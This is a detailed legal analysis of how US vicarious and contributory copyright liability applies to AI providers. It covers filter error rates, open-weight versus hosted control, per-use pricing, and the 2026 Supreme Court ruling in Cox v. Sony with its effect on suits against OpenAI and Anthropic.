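An invented example shows how hard it is to say whether a provider has "practical ability". Suppose that a provider handles 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are misuse. Its filter catches 99% of misuse and wrongly flags only 0.1% of lawful requests. This is how an average day would look:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 99 | 1 | 100 |
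| Lawful requests | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | about 10,100 | about 9,989,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only 99 of the roughly 10,100 flags, about 1%, are correct. Lawful requests outnumber misuse by about 100,000 to one, so even a filter with a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. If each flag took two minutes to review, the provider would need about 42 reviewers working eight-hour days to find 99 offenders.

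The provider could argue that it faces the same problem as the property website in *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), which the Ninth Circuit held could not pick out a studio's infringing photographs from the mass that users uploaded. But the court found insufficient evidence that Zillow had any technical means of identifying the photographs. The provider in the invented example has such means, and they reduce the material it must search by a factor of nearly a thousand.

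Whether 1% is good enough depends on what the provider does with a flag. If it closes an account after a single flag, it punishes about a hundred honest customers for every guilty one, and courts are unlikely to require that. If it only refuses the flagged request, it stops 99 of the 100 misuses and blocks one lawful request in a thousand. The provider therefore seems able to "stop or limit" the misuse. But the false alarms will probably fall mainly on certain customers, such as a parody magazine or a studio's own licensed toymaker, who may find the service useless.

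The provider can also wait for a pattern of flags before it acts. An ordinary customer who sends 1,000 lawful requests a day will attract about one false flag, while someone who sends 20 abusive ones will attract about 20 flags. OpenAI relies on the same idea when it acts against organisations that repeatedly send high-risk requests. But a popular app that sends a million lawful requests a day would collect about 1,000 false flags, and 20 more would not stand out. The provider's practical ability to supervise is therefore weakest with its largest deployers, unless they identify their users.

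Running a second filter on the flagged requests would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 98 true flags and 10 false ones, so roughly nine in ten would be right. In practice, two filters often make the same mistakes, because requests that trigger one tend to trigger the other.

If a provider's filter stops 99 of every 100 misuses, the one that gets through should not be enough to make the provider liable. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction lists failure to exercise the ability to supervise as an optional element, and a provider running its best filter can deny that failure. A provider that has such a filter but leaves it off for copyright is in a much worse position.

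### A licence that nobody can enforce

Film studios lost their 1984 case over Sony's video recorder partly because Sony had contact with its customers only when it sold them the machine. In 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the *New York Times* to pursue a contributory infringement claim against OpenAI and Microsoft, distinguishing them from Sony because they had an ongoing relationship with their users. An open-weight provider is much closer to Sony, and may not know who its users are if it gives its model away through other people's websites.

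A developer that publishes its model's weights may still have a legal right over what users do with them, even if it has little practical control. Some developers use licences that forbid certain uses. BigScience, a research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM under one, and reserved the right to restrict how people use the model and to modify its outputs through updates. This right is almost as strong on paper as Napster's right to close accounts, but BigScience has no accounts to close, and users can decline to install updates. Other developers choose permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which let people use the model as they like, so these developers lack the legal right as well.

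The available evidence suggests that these restrictions do little to stop determined people. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Meta's Llama model, although Meta's policy prohibited military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not switch the tool off. The original Stable Diffusion licence prohibited exploiting or harming children, yet altered open-weight image models are the usual tools for making the synthetic abuse images that Casper and colleagues describe. These examples do not show how often people break such licences, because users who read the terms and comply go unnoticed.

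A developer could sue for breach, but it would first have to find the user. It might also have to prove that copyright protects model weights, which is unsettled because a training process, not a human author, sets their values. The owner of the infringed work can already sue the infringer, and a right to sue is different from the flea market operator's power to tell a vendor to leave.

Older file-sharing cases support the open-weight provider. Grokster's software had no central index like Napster's, and in 2004 the Ninth Circuit held that its distributor could not supervise what people did with it. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment a year later because the company had promoted infringement, but it did not decide whether the company had been able to supervise its users. *Amazon* also supports the provider. Ending a user's licence doesn't delete the user's copy of the model, just as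 ending an advertising contract didn't delete a website's pictures.

In the fine-tune case, the developer has a little influence. If the stranger posts the altered model on a public hosting site, the developer can complain to the site that the stranger has broken the licence. This might slow distribution, but indirect effects of this sort did not count in *Visa*, and people who have already downloaded the model will keep it. The hosting site has much more control over its own pages, rather like the flea market operator, because it can delete the file and ban the stranger.

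### Does the test reward giving up control?

The difference between the two kinds of provider gives rise to an argument that the test has a perverse effect. It runs as follows:

1. A provider is vicariously liable only if it has the right and ability to stop or limit the infringement when it happens.
2. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access has that ability, at least for some infringements.
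3. A company that publishes its weights does not.
4. Publishing does not make infringement any harder, and may make it easier, since users can delete the filters.
5. Companies take the risk of being sued into account when they decide whether to publish.

If all this is true, the law gives companies a reason to choose the form of release in which misuse is hardest to stop. It also discourages API providers from supervising carefully, since better monitoring gives claimants better evidence of control. Kaufman's worry about dummy concessions was an early version of the same point. But the department store would have kept an interest in the record counter, whereas an open-weight provider may give up both control and income.

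The Ninth Circuit's cases support the first three premises well. The fourth needs a qualification, because a developer can build some protection into the weights, as Meta did when it trained Llama not to repeat its training data. The fifth is a claim about how companies behave and is the hardest to establish, though Napster's interest in not knowing its users' names is some evidence for it.

The current test does not support holding an open-weight provider responsible for giving up the complete control it had before publication, though the argument is appealing as a matter of fairness. The Ninth Circuit assesses the ability to supervise at the time of the infringement, when the developer has none, and at the time of release there was no infringer to supervise. The nearest precedent for the argument is Kaufman's remark about dummy concessions, but Green had kept its power over Jalen. A store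 that sold its record business outright would have been neither the buyer's supervisor nor its landlord.

Defenders of the test can say instead that it was never meant to judge the decision to publish, which other rules cover. If a company publishes a model and encourages people to copy films with it, inducement applies. If publishing was careless, a victim may be able to sue in negligence. This is a good answer in principle, and it means that losing control doesn't make a developer immune. But those rules require the claimant to prove intent or carelessness, while vicarious liability requires neither, so a developer still improves its position by giving up control.

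The most practical objection is that companies publish weights for business reasons. They may want other firms to build on their models, or to weaken a rival that charges for access. A company that earns billions from its API would lose far more by publishing its best model than it could save in copyright damages, so the incentive is probably too small to change its decision. The incentive is more likely to matter for a company whose model earns little and is good at something that attracts lawsuits, such as drawing famous characters. Such a company could publish the weights and let others run the model as a service, which would shift most of the vicarious risk to them.

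A different test could reduce the incentive. In 2007 the copyright scholars Peter Menell and David Nimmer proposed borrowing the "reasonable alternative design" test from product liability law. A court would ask whether a safer design was feasible when the product came out, and whether the reduction in harm would have outweighed the loss of usefulness. They thought Sony would still have won its case, because the feasible changes to its video recorder would have spoiled lawful uses and done little for the studios.

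For AI, the test would have to cover a company's conduct as well as its product, because a hosted model is partly a service. A court could consider whether the company removed duplicates from its training data to reduce memorisation, tested the model by trying to make it infringe, filtered prompts and outputs, and banned repeat offenders. The last two steps are possible only with a hosted model. An open-weight provider can take the first two before release, so it could no longer win simply by pointing out that it had lost control of the model. Congress could pair the test with protection from vicarious liability for companies that take reasonable precautions, so that an API provider would not be worse off for being able to monitor its users.

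The drawback is uncertainty, because safeguards change every few months. A jury might have to decide in 2030 what was reasonable in 2026, with most of the evidence in the defendant's own files. Developers might also hesitate to invent a better filter if courts would then hold them to it. And courts have little room to adopt the proposal themselves. Menell and Nimmer proposed it for cases about products that help people infringe. After *Cox*, contributory liability in those cases requires intent, which a badly designed product does not prove on its own.

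## Direct financial benefit

A provider that can stop its users' infringement is vicariously liable only if it also has a direct financial interest in that infringement. American courts recognise two kinds. In the first, the defendant earns money from the infringing acts themselves, as H. L. Green did by taking 10% or 12% of the record department's sales. In the second, infringement is a "draw", meaning it brings in customers who pay the defendant for something else. For example, a dance hall sells more tickets if the band plays popular songs.

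For an AI company, the first reading makes its price list important, while the second depends on why its customers came.

### The draw and its limits

The operator of the Fresno flea market argued for only the first reading. It took no commission on the counterfeit recordings and charged vendors a low daily rent, so it compared itself to a landlord. Judge Schroeder rejected the comparison because people who came for cheap counterfeits also paid the operator for admission, parking and food. She relied in part on an older case that held a race track owner liable for infringement by a band that entertained people who were not watching the horses. In *Napster*, the Ninth Circuit found that pirated music was a draw, although the company made no money directly from its users' copying, because the music attracted more users and Napster's future revenue depended on having more users.

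Almost any popular business could have a financial interest in this sense, and the Ninth Circuit later set some limits. In 2000 a man scanned stories by the science fiction writer Harlan Ellison and posted them to Usenet, a network of discussion groups. Copies reached the servers of AOL, an internet provider, and Ellison sued. The trial judge thought Usenet was too small a part of AOL's business to count as a draw. Judge Pregerson disagreed in *Ellison v. Robertson* (2004). A claimant has to show a causal relationship between the infringement and some financial benefit to the defendant. The benefit can be tiny compared with the defendant's total profits, because otherwise the biggest companies would be the safest from liability.

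Ellison still lost, because he had no evidence that anyone had joined AOL for the infringing copies or left when they disappeared. He had only a securities filing showing how much AOL depended on subscribers, and evidence that many subscribers had asked about AOL blocking the group that carried his stories. Pregerson distinguished a draw from "an added benefit", something customers like but did not come for. He also cited guidance in a Senate report that flat periodic fees ordinarily don't count as a direct benefit unless the value of the service lies in access to infringing material.

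The Ninth Circuit set the second limit in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017). Giganews sold access to Usenet, and Perfect 10, which had sued Google over its photographs, had evidence that some subscribers joined to get pirated material. The court required evidence that they had joined to get Perfect 10's material. It relied partly on the constitutional requirement that a claimant have suffered an injury traceable to the defendant's conduct. If general piracy were enough, Perfect 10 could win because of wrongs done to other copyright owners.

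The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, says in its summary *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* that the ruling conflicts with those of other federal appeals courts. Under the rule, a service could attract most of its customers through piracy and still have no direct financial interest in the infringement of any particular owner's work, if the draw of each owner's works was too small to prove.

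### Cox's flat fee

A jury originally found Cox, the internet provider in the 2026 Supreme Court case, liable on both theories of secondary liability for the infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion. Record companies had sent Cox 163,148 infringement notices over two years. In that time it cut off 32 subscribers for breaking its acceptable use policy and more than 600,000 for not paying their bills.

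In *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024), the Fourth Circuit reversed a verdict that Cox was vicariously liable for its subscribers' copyright infringement. Cox charged for internet access and would have collected the same fees if every subscriber had stopped infringing. The evidence included an internal message about a repeat infringer. The writer expected the customer to offend again but proposed one more chance, noting that "[H]e pays 317.63 a month." The trial judge thought this was the financial interest the law required, but the message showed only that Cox profited from keeping the customer, not from the customer's infringement.

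Sony, one of the record companies, also argued that infringement drew people to Cox, since about 13% of the traffic on its network was peer-to-peer file-sharing and more than 99% of that was infringing. The court replied that people need the internet for countless reasons, and nobody had shown that a subscriber chose Cox over a competitor because it was lenient toward infringers. Sony argued too that infringers paid more. Cox charged higher fees for faster service, and residential subscribers with twenty or more infringement notices paid more on average than those with one or two. But a household might buy a faster connection to stream films lawfully or because many people live there, and Sony's own expert did not claim to know why anybody had upgraded.

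Sony asked the Supreme Court to review the vicarious liability ruling. The U.S. Department of Justice advised against it in a brief in May 2025, comparing Cox to a landlord who would rather not lose rent by evicting an infringing tenant but has no financial interest in the infringement itself. The Court declined to hear Sony's petition on 30 June 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Inc*. It heard Cox's appeal instead, and in March 2026 it held that Cox was not contributorily liable either.

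The Fourth Circuit's ruling on flat fees therefore still stands. It binds federal courts in Virginia, Maryland, the Carolinas and West Virginia, and courts elsewhere may follow it. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling, but that does not mean the Court agreed with it. Sony (Sony Music Entertainment, 2024) had argued that if the concept of a "draw" covers a flea market, it also covers Cox, and the Court has never decided whether that is right.

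### Twenty dollars earned in two ways

To see what the flat-fee ruling could mean for AI, suppose the customer in the image case makes 500 unlawful pictures of the studio's character in a month. One provider charges $0.04 a picture and another charges a $20 monthly subscription, so each receives $20. Each picture costs either provider $0.01 in computing.

| Unlawful pictures in the month | Per-picture provider: income | After computing costs | Subscription provider: income | After computing costs |
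|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| 500 | $20 | $15 | $20 | $15 |
| 1,000 | $40 | $30 | $20 | $10 |
| 2,500 | $100 | $75 | $20 | −$5 |

At 500 pictures, both providers have earned the same amount from the customer, but only the first provider earns more with each infringing picture. The subscription provider can use Cox's defence, because it would have received its $20 even if the customer had made only lawful pictures. Beyond 2,000 pictures, it loses money on this customer.

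The per-picture provider would have a weak argument if it claimed no special interest in infringement because it also charges $0.04 for a landscape. Green's percentage applied to lawful records as well as bootlegs, and Judge Kaufman still held that the store had a direct interest in the bootlegs. A federal court in New York reasoned similarly in *Arista Records v. Usenet.com* (2009), quoted in the legal blog IP in Brief. The court found a direct benefit because the defendants' revenue rose with the volume of downloads, most of which were infringing.

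Creative Commons' *Style, Copyright, and Generative AI Part 2*, a 2023 blog post, argues that Midjourney and Stable Diffusion earn the same whatever people do with them, so they have no direct interest in infringement. The argument works for a flat subscription but not for a provider that charges per picture, unless the customer would have bought as many lawful pictures instead. That seems unlikely for a customer whose business is selling pictures of one famous character.

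Per-use pricing also helps a claimant overcome *Giganews*. A copyright owner suing a subscription service must show that its own work attracted subscribers, which Disney might be able to do but an obscure illustrator almost certainly could not. If the provider charges for each picture, the illustrator can point to the $0.04 the provider received for a copy of the illustrator's own drawing. The amount doesn't matter under *Ellison*, though the illustrator would still have to prove control.

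Only one court is known to have applied this reasoning to an AI provider, and it did so at an early stage of the case. Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics that its Claude models produced, alleging that Anthropic was paid once when a user requested their lyrics and again when the API produced them. The federal court in northern California accepted this theory in March 2025 but dismissed the vicarious claim, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). After the publishers amended their complaint, Judge Eumi Lee let the claim go ahead in the *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), and also found it plausible that the lyrics drew customers to Claude. At that stage a judge has to assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the order shows that she considered the theory legally sound, but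 not that the publishers could have proved it.

The music publishers suing Anthropic never tried to prove a direct financial benefit. In April 2026 they permanently dropped their contributory and vicarious claims. Concord Music Group's *Publishers’ Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026) gives no reason, but Complete Music Update's *Fallout from Cox mega-damages reversal continues as publishers streamline Anthropic claims* (2026) attributes the decision to the Supreme Court's ruling in Cox. The publishers also withdrew the vicarious claim in a second suit, where they can bring it again, and Wieduwilt's *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling* gives the same explanation.

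That explanation fits the contributory claim better than the vicarious one, which the Supreme Court had not considered. Weak evidence may also have played a part. Anthropic was about to move for summary judgment, which would have tested the publishers' proof. A vicarious claim requires infringement by someone else, and Loeb & Loeb report that the publishers appeared to concede at an earlier hearing that they or their investigators had written some of the prompts in their examples.

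### Should the price structure matter?

There is a decent argument that per-image fees should count as a direct financial benefit. Vicarious liability is aimed at people who profit from a wrong they could stop. A provider that charges per image earns more the more its customer infringes, so it has a financial reason to leave its filter off, and the customers who infringe most may be among its most profitable. A subscription provider lacks that reason because its fee is fixed, and it would rather those customers generated fewer images.

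But the studio suffers the same harm in both cases, and a company can change its prices more easily than its conduct. The per-picture provider could sell bundles of 500 pictures for $20. A customer who infringes would then pay nothing extra for the 499th picture but another $20 for the 501st. These bundles resemble Cox's faster tiers, except that the claimant might have better evidence. Nobody knew why Cox's customers upgraded, but an AI provider may have logs of what a customer was drawing when the bundle ran out.

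Pricing is better treated as evidence of a direct financial benefit than as the test for one. Under both *Ellison* and the Fourth Circuit's ruling, the benefit in effect depends on what the defendant would lose if the infringement stopped. That loss is usually easy to work out with per-use pricing. With a subscription, a claimant needs other evidence, which a provider may create by turning on a filter. If cancellations double the month after the filter starts blocking a studio's characters, the studio has the evidence that the plaintiff in *Ellison* lacked. If cancellations do not rise, the provider has a good defence.

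A provider cannot disprove direct financial benefit by showing that it loses money overall. Eric Goldman's blog, commenting on the Fourth Circuit's decision, noted that under *Napster* a defendant can have a direct financial interest without making any profit.

### Free users, advertisers and middlemen

Free users pay no fee, and every picture they make costs the provider money. *Napster* shows that this is not a complete defence, because free users can be valuable to a company that expects to earn from them later. The claimant would have to show that its works attracted those users. The clearest case would be a free user who reaches the daily limit while generating pictures of the studio's character and immediately buys a subscription to continue.

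Advertising can work like per-use pricing even if users pay nothing. If advertisers pay for each view and every request displays another advertisement, each infringing request earns the provider a little more. The flea market case is comparable, since people who came for infringing goods also paid for parking. If an advertiser pays a fixed monthly sum, the claimant must again prove that the ability to infringe draws users to the service.

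In the hosted-app case, the deployer and the provider may have different financial interests in the same picture. Suppose the deployer charges its users $10 a month and pays the provider $0.04 a picture. If a user makes 500 unlawful pictures in a month, the deployer pays the provider $20 and loses $10 on that user, while the provider receives $20. The provider therefore has the stronger financial interest, although the deployer has more control over the user. This would favor the deployer unless the app's main attraction is that it draws famous characters, in which case its flat fee would probably count as a direct financial benefit under the exception in the Senate report.

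Suppose a cloud company sells access to another developer's model for $20, keeps $14, and passes $6 to the developer. The developer's share works like Green's commission, so both companies would probably have a direct financial interest. Any dispute would then be about control, and on that question the developer may be more like the credit card networks that Perfect 10 sued. If the cloud company instead pays a fixed annual fee for the model, the developer is closer to a landlord collecting rent.

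The rules above apply to copyright. In the fraud case, the provider earns fees from the scam caller's scripts and audio, but no general rule makes a company liable for a wrong because it took the wrongdoer's money. Some statutes on particular harms do impose liability on those who knowingly benefit.

### What an open-weight provider gains

A developer that releases its model weights for free earns nothing when someone uses them to make an infringing image, so a claim fails under the first reading of the test. A claimant would have to rely on indirect gains, four of which are worth examining.

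If the developer also sells access to a hosted version of the model, it has the same exposure for those customers' use as any other API provider. For images that people generate by running the free model on their own computers, the claimant would have to show that the free model's ability to copy the claimant's work drew paying customers to the hosted version. This is possible in principle but would be hard to prove.

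A licence might let most people use the model for free but require large firms to pay. A fixed payment resembles rent. A percentage of a firm's sales resembles Green's commission, and could give the developer a direct interest in that firm's infringement. It would not give the developer an interest in what the stranger in the fine-tune case does, because the stranger pays nothing.

Reputation is less promising as a direct financial benefit. The Fourth Circuit's opinion in *Cox* describes *Leonard v. Stemtech* (2016), in which a nutritional supplement company was liable because its distributors advertised with infringing photographs, which helped sell its products. A picture from an altered model would similarly have to bring business to the original developer. If people merely think well of a model because it can draw anything, that is probably the sort of added benefit that *Ellison* excludes.

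A claimant's best argument may be that infringement raises the value of the company. In *Nelson-Salabes v. Morningside* (2002), a property owner was liable for a builder's use of copyrighted architectural drawings, partly because the owner stood to gain from any increase in the project's value. Napster's growing user base was a similar asset. An AI company might be in much the same position if investors value it by its downloads and people download its model to copy films.

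But the building in *Nelson-Salabes* was made from the infringing drawings, so the infringement was closely linked to its value. A claimant suing an AI company would need to prove that people downloaded the model partly because of the claimant's works, and that those downloads affected the share price. Arguing that the downloaders avoided paying for a licence would not help, because the Ninth Circuit's commentary on its jury instructions states that a direct infringer's saving on licence fees is not, on its own, a direct benefit to somebody else.

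A claimant who proved a direct financial benefit would still have to prove control, which open-weight providers normally lack. The financial benefit requirement will therefore rarely decide a case against them.

### The objection that every service profits from misuse

Any successful general-purpose service earns some revenue from customers who misuse it. An electricity company sells more power if a tenant runs a bootleg record press, and a copy shop that charges by the page earns more when a student copies a whole textbook. If that revenue counts as a direct financial interest, the financial half of the test seems to exclude almost no business that charges by use.

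Sony came close to accepting this in its petition, arguing that "profit from a business that permits infringement is profit from infringement", a rule that would also cover subscriptions. The Fourth Circuit avoided the problem by reading the financial requirement narrowly. That reading protects internet providers, but it would not protect the electricity company, which charges by the unit.

The better reply is that the supervision requirement limits liability. The electricity company can't see what the tenant is making, and its only remedy is to cut off the power, which affects the infringement without giving the company control over it. *Ellison* could disregard the size of the financial benefit partly because a claimant must prove control separately. A service that earns a little from misuse it cannot detect or stop is therefore not vicariously liable.

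This reply helps an API provider much less, because the provider usually has the legal right and technical ability to refuse a request. If it also charges by use, it may meet both parts of the test whenever a customer copies a work that its filter could have recognised. Its main protection is then its effort to prevent infringement, since the Supreme Court in *Grokster* described vicarious infringers as those who profit from infringement while choosing not to use their power to prevent it. On this view, a provider that took the customer's $0.04 would risk liability only if it ignored infringement it could detect.

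The Department of Justice suggested a more sweeping limit in its brief. Vicarious liability usually concerns people who work for the defendant, as a band works for a dance hall, but Cox's infringers were its customers. The department doubted that a dance hall would be liable if audience members recorded the concert on their phones. If courts adopted this distinction, most vicarious claims against AI providers would fail, however the providers charge. But the Ninth Circuit would have to abandon its own precedent, because Napster's infringers were also its users. The concert comparison is also imperfect, because the audience records on its own phones, while an API provider generates the image on its own computers.

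## Knowledge and material contribution before and after Cox v. Sony

A company can be vicariously liable for infringement it knew nothing about, but contributory liability depends on what it knew or intended. For more than fifty years, U.S. appeals courts held that knowingly giving substantial help to an infringer was enough for contributory liability. The Supreme Court replaced that rule with a stricter one in Cox v. Sony in March 2026. Since then, the news publishers suing OpenAI and the music publishers suing Anthropic have dropped the claims that relied on the old rule.

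### A concert agency and a video recorder

The standard wording of the old rule comes from a case against Columbia Artists Management, an agency for musicians. The agency organised local associations in places too small for a commercial promoter and booked about 3,000 concerts a year through them. It asked the performers what they would play, had the programmes printed and sold them to the associations. In January 1965 its artists performed "Bess, You Is My Woman Now" in Port Washington without a licence. The agency deliberately did not seek one because it thought any infringement was somebody else's responsibility.

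In *Gershwin Publishing Corporation v. Columbia Artists Management, Inc.*, Judge Anderson (1971) held the management agency liable for performers' copyright infringement. He defined a contributory infringer as someone who, "with knowledge of the infringing activity, induces, causes or materially contributes" to another person's infringement. The agency knew that the performers were playing copyrighted songs and that nobody would get a licence, and it had created the audience for the performances. Anderson also cited a ruling about bootleg records, which held that an advertising agency, a radio station that broadcast the advertisements and a firm that shipped the records could all be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that the records were bootlegs.

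This rule suits a defendant who deals with a particular infringer, but it is harder to apply to a manufacturer that sells the same machine to everyone. Film studios sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder, arguing that Sony gave people the means to copy television programmes at home. Americans owned about 800,000 video recorders at the time of the trial and had bought about 10 million by the time the Supreme Court first heard the case. The law professor Tyler Ochoa recounts on Eric Goldman's blog that the justices initially voted five to four for the studios, but Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reconsidered, and Sony won five to four after a second hearing.

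In *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.*, Justice Stevens (1984) borrowed a rule from patent law, which lets people sell ordinary goods without being liable for what buyers do with them. Under this rule, selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial lawful uses. He found that the video recorder qualified because some copyright owners, including the big sports leagues and the children's presenter Fred Rogers, did not mind viewers recording their programmes to watch later, and because doing this at home was lawful even if the copyright owner objected.

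### How much a provider had to know

Online services fell somewhere between the concert agency and Sony. They served the general public, but they had an ongoing relationship with each user and could find out what a particular user was doing. The appeals courts applied *Gershwin* to them but disagreed about how specific a service's knowledge of infringement had to be.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, accepted "actual or constructive knowledge", so a company could be liable for infringement it should have known about. The Ninth Circuit was stricter, and in *Napster* it required knowledge of specific infringing files. In *Amazon* it held that a computer service is liable if it actually knows that specific infringing material is available on its system, could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, and keeps providing access anyway. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas,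 followed this approach in a case against Grande, an internet provider. In *Cox* the Fourth Circuit held that supplying a product knowing that the recipient would use it to infringe was enough for contributory liability.

If an image generator's staff read in the newspapers that customers are using it to draw a studio's cartoon characters, the studio could argue in New York that the company had reason to know about the infringement. In California, the studio would have to show that the company knew about particular pictures, usually because the studio had sent it a complaint.

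### Why API providers looked exposed

Once it received a complaint, an API provider was at serious risk of liability under either version of the test. The complaint identified specific pictures, and the provider could check its logs to see which account had made them. Its own computers had produced the pictures, which is a much larger contribution than printing a concert programme. It could also take simple measures, such as refusing prompts that named the character or closing the account.

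Logs can also show how much a provider could have known before anyone complained. In March 2026 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs that predate its filter against repeating books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A copyright owner could search such logs for copying and point to the later filter as a simple measure OpenAI might have taken sooner.

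Before the Supreme Court decided *Cox*, Judge Stein twice let contributory claims against OpenAI proceed on the basis of constructive knowledge. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp.* (2025) summarises the first ruling, made in April 2025 for the news organisations. In *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025), issued on 15 December 2025, he refused to dismiss a contributory claim by Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and IGN. The Supreme Court had heard *Cox* two weeks earlier, and *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright lawsuits, warned that the justices might soon make relying on constructive knowledge a legal error.

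The provider's one good answer was that a complaint describes past infringement, and knowing that a customer copied a character last month is different from knowing that the customer will do it again. Cox made this argument on appeal, but the Fourth Circuit refused to consider it because Cox had not made it to the trial judge.

Under the old rule, a provider that investigated complaints thoroughly acquired the knowledge that could make it liable, while a provider that kept no records could plead ignorance, at least in California. Vicarious liability still has a similar awkward side effect. An open-weight provider was safer under the old rule than either of those providers because, like Sony, it had supplied a general-purpose product and had no further help to withdraw by the time anyone complained about a user.

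### What the Supreme Court decided in Cox

The case against Cox Communications was very strong under the old rule. Cox could match the IP addresses in the record companies' 163,148 notices to accounts. Its thirteen-step policy was supposed to escalate from warnings to disconnection, but it had disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement. The jury found that Cox had acted wilfully and awarded $1 billion, slightly less than $100,000 a work. The Fourth Circuit upheld the finding of contributory liability because there was evidence that Cox knew about specific repeat infringers, expected them to continue and kept serving them for the money. It rejected the finding of vicarious liability and ordered a new trial on damages.

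On 25 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment. All nine justices agreed on the outcome, and six joined Justice Thomas's opinion. The majority held that contributory liability requires intent, which a copyright owner can prove only by showing inducement or a service tailored to infringement. Cox had done neither, because it had warned and suspended infringing subscribers and internet access has many lawful uses.

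Thomas began with the fact that the Copyright Act has no provision on liability for other people's infringement. Because Congress usually says so when it wants such liability, he was "loath to expand" it beyond what the Court had already recognised. He found two forms in the Court's earlier decisions, inducement in *Grokster* and tailoring in *Sony*, and noted that patent law has the same two.

The Court also warned in those decisions against relying on knowledge. In 1911 it held a film company liable for advertising an unlicensed film of *Ben-Hur* to theatres, but remarked that a seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of a buyer's unlawful plans would not make the seller liable. In *Grokster* it added that a company is not liable merely for failing to prevent infringement. Thomas therefore reasoned that holding Cox liable for not disconnecting subscribers would create a new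 kind of liability.

Since 1998 a safe harbour has protected internet providers that disconnect repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. The record companies also argued that Congress would have had little reason to create it if providers faced no liability without it. Thomas replied that the safe harbour only creates defences, and that the statute forbids courts from holding a provider's failure to qualify against it.

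Ochoa points out that the new part of the ruling is the word "only". The Court's earlier decisions had established that each of the two routes was sufficient, but not that they were the only ones. Thomas took the tailoring rule from a three-justice concurrence in *Grokster*. Ochoa also objects that Thomas ignored five decades of appeals court decisions and the difference between a product and a service. When Sony sold video recorders, it could not tell which customers would infringe, but a service provider can learn this and stop serving them.

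The second objection has more force against an AI company than it had against Cox, because an API provider makes the infringing picture, whereas Cox only carried the files. But the majority's test does not depend on how much help the provider gives. A lower court that wanted to treat AI companies more strictly would have to draw a distinction that Thomas did not, or decide that the provider is the direct infringer.

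The Court did not decide vicarious liability, so an API provider's control and pricing matter as much as they did. Ochoa expects copyright owners to rely more on vicarious claims. He thinks an honest reading of *Cox* should make those claims equally doubtful against companies that sell internet access, but that leaves plenty of room to argue about companies that do more than sell access.

### Justice Sotomayor's third route

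Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the limit of two routes to liability and would have kept a third, aiding and abetting. In *Sony* the Court had reasoned that the Copyright Act's silence did not rule out secondary liability, because almost every area of law has some form of it. In *Grokster* it had said that *Sony* did not displace other theories based on fault. Sotomayor therefore thought that Thomas was ruling out theories that the Court had deliberately left available.

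She also worried that providers who face no realistic risk of liability have little reason to satisfy the conditions of the safe harbour. Her example in the U.S. Supreme Court decision was an internet provider that sells a connection to a company, knowing that the company's website contains only pirated material. Under the majority's rule, the provider is not liable.

Sotomayor's own test still requires the defendant to intend to help the wrongdoer succeed, a requirement the Court had explained in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a terrorism case. But she would let a court infer that intent if the defendant acted knowing that a wrong was certain, or substantially certain, to follow.

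Cox would win even under this test, because it didn't know enough. Supplying an internet connection is not blameworthy in itself, and the notices didn't identify who was infringing. After three notices about a family home, Cox would know that somebody was likely to use that connection to infringe again, but not whether it was a parent, a child or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Identifying the infringer was even harder at universities, hospitals and military bases. Cox also sold connections to regional internet providers, each with thousands of customers whom Cox could not identify.

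An API provider often has the information that Cox lacked. If one person runs an account, the logs link that person's account to each prompt and image. The provider also acts each time it generates an image, whereas Cox was accused of failing to disconnect people. In the image case, a provider that ignored a well-documented complaint might lose under Sotomayor's test. If the deployer sends no identifiers, the hosted-app case is more like that of the regional internet provider, and the model provider could use the argument that worked for Cox.

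### The news publishers give up a claim

When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it mainly argued that OpenAI itself infringed. As a fallback, it pleaded a contributory claim that if users were the direct infringers when ChatGPT reproduced an article, both companies had materially contributed. This was one of several contributory claims in the suit.

On 11 June 2026 OpenAI asked Judge Stein to throw out four news companies' contributory claims because of *Cox* (Clough, 2026, *OpenAI Says High Court Curbed Some News Org IP Claims*). Two weeks later, in *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026), The New York Times agreed to drop its fallback contributory claim and asked permission to rewrite the other, which accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI infringe. The new version would have alleged that Microsoft induced OpenAI to infringe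 and supplied it with tools tailored to infringement.

In August, Stein permanently dismissed the material-contribution claims about users, in orders quoted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*. He refused to allow the new claims against Microsoft because the newspapers had not shown good cause for amending "at this late stage of the litigations" (MLex, *US judge denies motion to amend contributory infringement claims against Microsoft*, 2026), so he did not decide whether they could have met the *Cox* test. Ziff Davis also dropped its contributory claim, but it can sue again over the part Stein had put on hold, which concerned newer models, including GPT-5.

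Stein also did not decide whether *Cox* protects a chatbot company. He denied OpenAI's motion as moot because the publishers had already conceded what OpenAI sought. Their concession is still decent evidence of how well-funded claimants with good lawyers read *Cox*, since the publishers had spent more than two years on the case and had the logs.

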